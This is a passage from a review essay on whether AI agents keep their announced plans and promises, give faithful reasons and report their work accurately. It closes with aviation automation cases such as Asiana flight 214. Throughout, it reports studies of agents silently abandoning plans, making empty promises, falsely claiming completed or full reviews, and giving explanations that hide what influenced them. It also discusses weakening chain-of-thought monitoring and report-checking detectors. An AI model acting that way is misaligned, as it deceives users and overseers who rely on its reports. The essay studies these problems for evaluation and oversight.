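| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma 4 | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
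| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

According to the paper's abstract, agents preserved 22–45% of their plans on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but this omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench, so the range should be 12–45%. It also excludes WebArena, where agents preserved 42–68% of their plans. Oota and colleagues attribute WebArena's better results to short plans averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, similar to the other benchmarks. Something else about the website tasks probably made the plans easier to follow.

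These percentages are rough. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the checker's agreement was 0.31 with one human annotator and 0.34 with the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly better (0.35), so even people find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan.

The scoring is also all-or-nothing, which makes long plans look worse. An agent that skips one step in ten gets the same score as one that ignores the plan. But the number of steps can't explain the whole difference from poker. Assuming departures are unrelated, an agent that departed from each step 1% of the time would follow 94% of six-step plans in full. To follow only 25% in full, it would have to depart from about one step in five.

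### Delay, habit and surprise

The poker and auction agents stated a decision and acted on it almost immediately. A coding agent may open dozens of files and read pages of error messages between announcing a step and taking it, and by then the plan is a small part of the text in its context.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether reminding a coding agent of its plan helps. They analysed 21,120 runs of the agent with four different models. In the standard condition, the agent's instructions gave it a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely and raised the success rates of all four models.

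Their adherence score gives partial credit. It is the cube root of the product of three numbers:

- **Coverage:** the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out.
- **Order:** the share of the planned phases that it did in the right order.
- **Fidelity:** the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned.

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, and the geometric mean of these scores is 0.63.

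The plan also conflicted with the agents' habits from training. When the instructions said to patch the code before writing a reproduction test, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. Agents given no plan still followed much of the standard one. People had written the plans in these cases, but an agent's own plan could conflict with its habits in the same way.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test for easy bugs, whose reports probably already showed where the problem was. And following the plan sometimes did harm. Several agents wrote a faulty reproduction test because the plan required one, then kept changing their patch in a futile attempt to pass it. Without a plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug.

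Agents doing the household tasks have similar reasons to depart from their plans. Suppose an agent announces that it will look for a mug in the first drawer, then in the second, and then wash the mug. If the mug is in the first drawer, the agent should skip the second, but Oota and colleagues' checker would count the plan as broken. A poker agent doesn't encounter such surprises between deciding and acting.

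### When the decision settles

The timing of an announcement matters even within a single response. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its choice changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The move it chose at the last interruption was always the one it went on to make.

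An agent that announces its next move early in its reasoning may therefore make a different one. The poker agents stated their decision after they had finished reasoning, when it was most likely to be final.

An agent can also state a relevant fact correctly and then act against it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model chose to walk into a wall even though, in a separate query, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way. To measure such mismatches more generally, they estimated the agent's beliefs from the model's internal activity and its preferences from its moves. Their belief–action gap is the expected value of the best available move minus that of the chosen move, given those beliefs and preferences. For example, if an agent is 80% sure that the key is to the left and values only reaching the key, going left is worth 0.8 and going right 0.2, so going right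 gives a gap of 0.6.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Better knowledge of the maze doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the agent's exact position was harder to decode from the model's activity after reasoning than before.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the agent's preferences were estimated poorly. The estimates predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from errors in these estimates.

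### What holds an agent to its word

An agent can agree to a method and then break the agreement within the same response. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave six models 50 files to check and measured whether they opened each one individually, as auditors sometimes must. A batch tool could check all the files at once. With the default wording, none of the models opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 had said it would follow the instructions in all ten of its sessions.

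The result depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Shin gives the default prompt as "check these files", so it isn't clear how firmly it asked for individual reading. When the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually, but Llama 3.3 opened only 10% and GPT-4o opened none. All six models are now old.

Compliance also depended on the type of instruction. Agents told to record a reason for each decision did so 97% of the time, but agents told to find and mask personal data before analysing a document did so only 4% of the time, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards the text people see and not the steps behind it. This fits the results, since written reasons are visible and masking is not. However, the main experiments didn't test the explanation,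 because they didn't vary how models were trained.

Shin also argues formally that such training makes the gap inevitable, but the argument shows at most that the training doesn't close the gap. Shin's own experiments closed much of it without retraining. Removing the batch tool raised individual reading from 0% to 75%, and a single corrective message worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

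Removing a tool limits what an agent can do. Oota and colleagues instead put the plan in charge of what it did next. The agent chose one of four kinds of plan, and a fixed rule passed the task to a matching program, called an executor:

- **Predefined:** the agent writes the whole plan first, and the executor goes through it without changes.
- **Sequential:** the agent does one step, looks at the result, and may revise the remaining steps.
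- **Hierarchical:** a coordinator splits the task into subgoals and passes them to workers in order.
- **Search:** the agent writes several plans, the executor runs each one separately, and a judge picks the best result.

In the basic set-up, the agent could skip ahead in the plan. An executor prevents this by giving the agent only the current step. This guarantees the order of the steps but not that the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, agents completed every step of a predefined plan in 54% to 73% of tasks and every step of a hierarchical plan in 30% to 41%. Some of the failures occurred because agents ran out of allotted moves.

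The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 succeeded. In the middle four rows, the researchers imposed one kind of plan on every task.

| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in view but not enforced | 48% | 36% |
| Predefined executor | 56% | 37% |
| Sequential executor | 63% | 40% |
| Hierarchical executor | 84% | 44% |
| Search executor | 92% | 40% |
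| Executor for the kind of plan the agent chose | 72% | 42% |

The paper's main result is an increase over the unenforced plan, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, using the best executor for each benchmark. Gains were smaller when the agent chose the plan itself. The models matched plans to tasks no better than if they had chosen without seeing the task.

The predefined executor comes closest to testing adherence alone, because it holds the agent to its original plan. It raised success by eight percentage points on ALFWorld and one on SWE-bench. Most of the remaining gain came from dividing up the work, revising the plan or trying several plans. Search gets several attempts at each task, but this doesn't fully explain its advantage. When an agent without a plan had three attempts and the same judge chose among them, Search still did better on ALFWorld by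 12 to 38 points, depending on the model.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

Some announcements are false from the start because the agent has no way to do what it promises. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, begin with the philosopher John Searle's account of speech acts, in which a promise is defective if the speaker can't perform the promised act. For an agent's promise of later action to be sound, four conditions have to hold:

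- **Ability:** the agent has a tool that can do what it promises. "I'll email you the summary" fails without an email tool.
- **Timing:** the agent will be running at the promised time, or can schedule something that will start it.
- **Authority:** if someone else has to act, the agent can assign them the task. "A colleague will call you back" fails if the agent can't contact any colleagues.
- **Anchoring:** if the promise depends on a tool, such as a scheduler, the agent uses it before ending its turn.

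Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if the agent lacks the ability, timing or authority to keep it, and unanchored if the agent could have arranged the action but didn't.

Suppose the calendar assistant's owner writes on Thursday, "Remind me at nine tomorrow to send the price list."

| Assistant's set-up | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only when she writes | Replies "I'll remind you at nine" | Empty promise |
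| Has a reminder tool | Gives the same reply without using the tool | Unanchored promise |
| Either | Replies "Done, reminder set" without setting one | False claim |
| Has a reminder tool | Sets the reminder, then confirms it | Sound promise |
| Runs only when she writes | Explains that it can't, and suggests a phone alarm | Honest refusal |

An empty promise, an unanchored promise and a false claim all leave the owner expecting a reminder that won't come. She can't find out until after nine on Friday, but a program that checks which tools the assistant has and which it used can detect the problem on Thursday.

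Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests like this to four small open models. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their responses failed. Of all responses, 37.2% contained an empty promise and 8.7% a false claim. When the models had a scheduler, 14.8% failed.

The 45.9% failure rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and these failed about twice as often as requests adapted from real voice commands (52% against 26%). The automatic checker also flagged some acceptable replies. After correcting for these false alarms, the failure rate is at least 31.5%.

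Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, though the same model also judged them. It mostly explained that it couldn't do what the user had asked. When it had a scheduler, it arranged the action in 35% of responses and usually asked a question in the rest.

The researchers tried three remedies on the small models. The first added a few sentences to the prompt explaining when the model would run and what it could do afterwards. This reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. The second instructed the models to use the right tool or decline. It cut failures by 41 percentage points when the models had no tools, but when they had a scheduler, their refusal rate on requests they could have fulfilled rose by 9 points.

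In the third remedy, the checker flagged bad replies and the model rewrote them. This lowered failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where refusals hardly increased. Rewriting removes the promise of a reminder but does not set the reminder.

### Replanning and silent deviation

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents in 2,646 real coding sessions abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps on average. The researchers sorted steps into broad types such as reading, writing and running commands, so an edit to the wrong file could still count as the planned edit.

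How far an agent departed from its plan didn't predict whether a developer later changed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many of the departures may have been harmless or sensible, although an average can't show which. But a developer who expected the agent to run the tests could have been misled even if the code was fine. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the abandoned plan, so people can't rely on the report to learn of the change.

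Under a scoring guide in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an agent can get full marks after changing its plan if the change was necessary and it followed the new plan exactly. It gets low marks if it largely ignores its plan, or changes its plan and doesn't follow the new one.

An agent can satisfy that rule by rewriting its plan before every step. It will then always follow its latest plan, but nobody can use the plan to predict what it will do in an hour. Oota and colleagues' sequential agents completed 100% of their planned steps on ALFWorld, but they were allowed to revise the remaining steps as they went. A fuller evaluation would also record how long each announcement remained true and whether the agent announced each change before acting on it, because an agent that edits its plan afterwards to match what it did has still deviated silently.

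Coding sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study had a median of 59 actions, so announcing every small change of plan would overwhelm the user. If the calendar assistant planned to check one travel site and checks another instead, the owner doesn't need to know. The assistant should tell her when a change affects something she is relying on, would break a limit she has set, or is hard to undo.

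Suppose an assistant has told a user that it will book the 8 AM flight to London, but the flight sells out. It could write: "The 8 AM flight has sold out, so I haven't booked it. The 10:15 lands 40 minutes before your meeting and isn't refundable. Shall I buy it?" She learns which plan has changed and why, what the assistant proposes instead, and how that affects her day. The assistant waits for her answer because she couldn't get the money back. If it has already given a supplier her arrival time, it has to correct that too.

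## Are agents' stated reasons and reports of their work accurate?

If an assistant says the 8 AM flight has sold out, its user can check with the airline. She can't as easily check its claim that it moved the supplier's call because the dentist appointment is harder to rebook, since that claim is about how the assistant reached its decision.

### Planting a cue

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

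1. Ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

Suppose a model switches to the cued answer on 200 questions and mentions the cue in 50 of its explanations, for a score of 25%. Some of the switches may be due to chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If the researchers estimate that 20 were, and the model didn't mention the cue in any of those, excluding them raises the score to 50 out of 180, or 28%.

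In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations mention cues that influence their answers. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few solved multiple-choice examples, arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer. Only one mentioned the cue, and the others gave reasons about the question itself.

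Those models wrote a short explanation when prompted. Later reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which gives them more chances to mention what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When they used a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so readers who take length as a sign of care, as CRA's roadmap suggests people do, would tend to believe the unfaithful explanations.

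The calendar assistant's owner could run the same kind of test. If she suspects that it moves whichever appointment she booked last, she could give it two copies of the week that differ only in the order of booking. If it moves the call in one and the dentist in the other, the difficulty of rebooking the dentist can't have decided the choice. But if it moves the same appointment in both, she has ruled out only the order of booking, so a cue test can't show that an explanation is complete.

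### A correct rule and a different decision

An explanation can also fail because its steps don't lead to the decision, even when there is no hidden cue. The poker agents in the previous section almost always made the move they announced. Wang also tested whether that move followed from the reasoning before it.

In this part of the study, the agents had to write four labelled lines before acting. These gave their equity (roughly their chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, a rule restated from their instructions, and their decision. The pot odds are the amount an agent would have to pay to stay in, divided by what the pot would then contain. If the pot holds 100 chips and staying in costs 20, the pot odds are 20 ÷ 120, or 0.167. Wang's program estimated the true equity by simulating the rest of the hand 500 times.

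Claude Haiku 4.5 produced this example:

| Line | What the agent wrote | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 | Close enough to the simulated value to count as correct |
| Pot odds | 0.167 | Correct |
| Rule | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call | Matches the instructions |
| Decision | Call | The rule requires a raise, because 0.42 is above 0.217 |

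The agent justified calling by the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents", which the rule doesn't mention.

Claude's decisions differed from the reference program's in 731 of 1,928 cases, and Wang could classify 653 of these. Of those, 38% were cases where Claude had misjudged its equity, and 29% were close calls. In the other 33% (218 decisions), Claude estimated the inputs well enough and restated the rule correctly, but made a decision that contradicted the rule. All but one of those 218 were too cautious.

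Wang argues that faulty arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. That isn't quite right. Raising is the boldest move, so when the rule calls for a raise, any error is cautious. How many errors were cautious therefore depends partly on how often the rule called for a raise. The size of the errors is better evidence against faulty arithmetic. On average, the equity the agent had written down was 0.19 above the threshold for raising, too wide a gap to be a slip in comparing two numbers.

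Wang then had agents with the original instructions play against agents told to apply the rule mechanically and without second thoughts. The new instruction cut contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Including the rule in the prompt without the labelled lines hadn't reliably made any of the three models follow it. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted the rule in 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Claude in the first run. DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came mostly from misjudging its equity.

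Claude's caution may sometimes have been good poker, since the rule is crude and came from the researcher. But someone who read the first three lines would have expected a raise. Similarly, if an assistant writes "I always choose the cheapest refundable flight", lists the fares correctly and then books a more expensive flight, its stated reasoning misleads its owner about what it will do. She can catch the mismatch by applying the rule to the listed fares, without access to the model's internal workings.

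The quality of agents' explanations can also change independently of the quality of their decisions. In the auction study, Zhu and colleagues found that prompts laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved agents' bidding errors, but the agents' written plans showed no matching gain in understanding. Other prompts changed what the plans said without improving the bids. A developer who chose prompts by how sensible the plans sounded could have picked the wrong ones.

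### What models know about themselves

Faithful explanations would be easier to get if models could observe their own workings. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn from its behaviour. They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as which of two options it would choose. They trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. If the first model had no special access to itself, the second should have predicted its answers equally well.

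Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same records of Llama's behaviour, did so 31.8% of the time. Llama's advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long piece of writing. An assistant may therefore be able to predict whether it would choose the train or the plane, but not how it would handle a long negotiation.

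*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tested whether models can describe their internal states, which is different from predicting an answer. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as "bread", produces inside a model, then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported an unusual thought when no pattern had been added.

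Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an agent why it did something. The researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When they also added a pattern matching the word to the model's earlier internal activity, it often said it had meant to write the word and made up a reason. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal activity, but the reason it gave was still false.

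These models are one or two years old, and newer ones may do better. But a 20% success rate under the best conditions gives an owner little reason to treat "I moved it because..." as a reliable report of why the agent acted.

### When a false reason is still useful

Some researchers reply that an explanation needn't be faithful to be useful, because people mostly want to know what an agent will do next. Suppose a scheduling assistant says that when two appointments clash, it keeps medical appointments and moves calls, but it actually moves whichever one its owner booked last. She usually books the dentist months ahead and calls a few days ahead, so the stated reason correctly predicts what the assistant does in 95 of 100 clashes.

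The five failures matter more than their number suggests, because they happen when she needs to see a doctor urgently and the assistant cancels the doctor's appointment to keep a call that was already in the calendar. She also can't change what the assistant does by correcting its stated reason. If she tells it that supplier calls now come first, it may agree and still move whatever she booked last. A false reason can help her predict what the assistant will do in ordinary cases but mislead her in unusual ones or after she gives a new instruction.

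Written reasoning can also help an observer who doesn't assume it is accurate. In 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's test with cues that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models almost always wrote those steps out. A model can follow a professor's hint without mentioning it, but it was much less able to solve a long puzzle without writing out some of its reasoning.

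This depends on models continuing to need written steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects written reasoning to become a worse way to monitor models as they become more intelligent.

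Training may be able to counteract some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning gives more information about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it improved all three. The method aims for reasoning that predicts the output, the standard that defenders of useful but unfaithful explanations propose. It doesn't directly require that the written reasons caused the output.

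### Reports of finished work

A report of finished work is easier to check than a reason, because software can record each action as the agent takes it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used such records to test 12 models on five file-review tasks. The agents had to prepare a planning brief from a software team's backlog, check a set of mathematical proofs, or look for problems in code. The researchers also asked them to explain how they had scoped their review. Each model could take in all of a task's files at once, so no agent had to skip any.

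The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. By this lenient measure, agents read every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in the other runs. Its last row includes four open-weight models that the table doesn't list. Companies have since released newer versions of several of the other models.

| Model | Read every file | Incomplete, but claimed a full review | Incomplete, gap not mentioned | Incomplete and said so |
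|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Gemini refused the three code tasks, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.

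Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted. Those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, and those that admitted skipping files missed 77%, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. But when agents admitted skipping files, their users knew that someone still had to look at the remaining ones.

Requiring agents to share the work with subagents, which are copies or other models working under them, increased the proportion of reviews that were complete but didn't make the incomplete ones less likely to be misleading. For each of the six models in that experiment, between 83% and 100% of incomplete reviews with subagents still claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

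These rates come from demanding tasks and probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The researchers spread the evidence for defects across many files because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage.

False claims about a single action seem to be a much smaller problem for the strongest models. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol never falsely claimed to have completed an action in 5,860 replies to requests such as setting a reminder, although the same model judged the replies. But even with a memory tool available, 10.4% of the smaller models' replies falsely said that a preference had been saved. Setting a reminder takes one tool call, which a model can easily check, whereas reviewing dozens of files involves far more to keep track of and more work that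 the model could skip.

Developers have begun to measure whether agents report their work accurately. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which document a model's tests and risks, include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims unchecked. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

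Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards work that looks finished, but they didn't test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and reduced them by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. This may be because admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having stopped early on a long but feasible one.

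### What coding agents tell developers

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they also examined 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had conceded. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent reported that a repair would ensure the necessary database tables existed, but the code it had added to create them discarded every command because each began with a comment. The user discovered the problem after restarting the server and getting the same errors. Since all these cases depended on a user noticing the problem, mistakes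 that are harder to notice are probably underrepresented.

After a user objected, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and nearly six minutes of recorded agent activity. Some reports also had lasting effects. One agent added four items to a list of six, reported a total of 14, and had to correct the figure in a project file that later readers would rely on.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much these reports leave out. Their data also came from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't independent. A typical final report made four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the report could reconstruct little of the log, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

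Most of those omissions are probably harmless, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Leaving out more actions is also only a weak sign of trouble, as reports omitted just 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where a developer later changed the agent's code than in other sessions. Omitting a change of plan is more worrying, because reports tend to describe the work as if the agent had followed the plan it abandoned. A developer who compares the plan with the report may be reassured that they match, even though neither accurately describes what the agent did.

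### Checking a report against the log

A useful way to check an agent's claim is to work out what record would have to exist if it were true. The first two cases in this table come from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and the rest from Yang and colleagues.

| What the agent reported | What its log contained | What would have supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | Searches through the test files | A run of the tests after the last change |
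| It had created a request to merge its code | Commands that read earlier results | The command that creates the request |
| The new version was live and healthy | A health check of the previous version | A health check that names the new version |
| A code checker had found nothing wrong | A line saying that 236 files were checked | The checker's full output, including errors |
| A plugin should start normally | A test with a simulated client | Starting it in the real program |

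A simple program can catch the first two by looking for a missing command. The other three are harder to catch because the agent did run a check, but on the wrong version, with the results filtered out, or under easier conditions. Someone has to judge whether the evidence is about the same thing as the claim.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that checks whether an agent's report is faithful to earlier records. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split the report into separate claims, compare each with those records, and return the evidence for its verdict. They compared the tool with GPT-6 Astra given only the report, the records and a request to find unfaithful claims.

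| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installation normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards. The scores may also somewhat overstate the detector's performance because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their own labels may share errors with it.

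An AI checker needs testing before anyone relies on it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the logs supported agents' claims, then judged 99 of those claims by hand. The model found 67% of them supported, but the researchers found only 36% supported. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, which was probably too low.

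If a developer penalised only false claims, an agent could avoid the penalty by reporting almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides progress. A good evaluator should give the work the same mark in all three cases but prefer the accurate report.

The calendar assistant's report can be both accurate and short. If it says "The call is sorted," it claims an outcome that depends on the supplier. It could instead say "I've sent the invitation for noon in New York, and the supplier hasn't accepted yet." A program can find that action in the log, and the owner learns what is still open.

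## Does communicated intent prevent errors in aircraft and cars?

The calendar assistant's owner usually has hours to check what it tells her, but a pilot or driver may have only seconds. Aircraft and cars therefore communicate mostly through short, fixed messages, such as a word on a display, a chime or a spoken command. Even when a message is accurate, people can miss it, misunderstand it or follow a different instruction.

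### When the crew and the autopilot are in different modes

A mode is a setting that determines an automated system's goal. An airliner's autopilot may hold a chosen rate of descent in one mode and a chosen airspeed in another. In mode confusion, the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, and the display does not correct the belief.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied this problem with pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Its flight management system can follow a programmed route and change modes without a command from the pilot, for instance at a target altitude or to prevent an unsafe speed. Sarter and Woods sent 887 pilots at one airline a questionnaire asking them to describe times the system had surprised them, and 135 replied.

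The modes that control climbs and descents along the programmed route accounted for 63 of the reported problems. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew hadn't changed the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft should have started down, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. The computer then put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

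Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how common any of these surprises were.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience in such cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and asked questions during the flight.

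| What the researchers asked for | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 |
| The two main mode indications to expect during take-off | 5 |
| The altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode | 3 |

On the first question, 16 pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. They didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which at that speed would push the throttles forward again. Three realised they had left it out when the researchers asked about it directly. A pilot who forgets a step when describing a procedure might still perform it by habit, so the real error rate could be lower.

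Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, so they had little chance on ordinary flights to discover what they didn't understand. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's pointer and the steering bars vanished from the main display, but some pilots looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. The missing symbols correctly indicated that the signal was lost, but people are poor at noticing when something disappears. Passengers in the simulated car in *When2Talk* had similar difficulty interpreting its silence.

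These cockpits date from the 1980s, but Barshi writes in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* that people still struggle to supervise automation that behaves in ways they didn't anticipate.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing in San Francisco, killing three of its 291 passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives this sequence:

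1. The crew were landing by sight in clear weather. They managed the descent badly and were well above the correct path five nautical miles from the runway.
2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change speed". The aircraft was below the altitude selected on the control panel, so the autopilot began to climb towards it.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the automatic throttle to a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed.
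4. The pilot lowered the nose. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change to HOLD.
5. At 500 feet, the speed was a correct 137 knots, but it was falling. The engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The airline's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing, but they continued.
6. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They tried to climb away below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

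Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on flight operations in this case, explains that HOLD disengages the motors that move the thrust levers. Boeing added it so that pilots could adjust the thrust by hand without switching off the automatic throttle. The aircraft disclosed the mode by displaying its name, but "HOLD" doesn't make clear that nothing is controlling the speed, and someone who didn't know the system might take it to mean the opposite.

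According to *Asiana 214*, an article by the aviation news service AIN, the second pilot probably missed the change because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps. The procedure of switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, could also have rescued the crew by accident. The automatic throttle would have resumed control of the speed if both had been off at the same time, but they never were.

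Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that they had reasonably expected the automatic throttle to maintain it. KQED reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the throttle's behaviour. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the flight first among the causes. It also found that the system's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, had contributed.

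A clearer message might have helped, but this is uncertain because the crew also overlooked the falling airspeed, the idle thrust levers and the lights beside the runway that showed the plane was too low. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring partly to fatigue, heavy workload and reliance on automation, and tired people can also miss a clear message.

### Climb or descend

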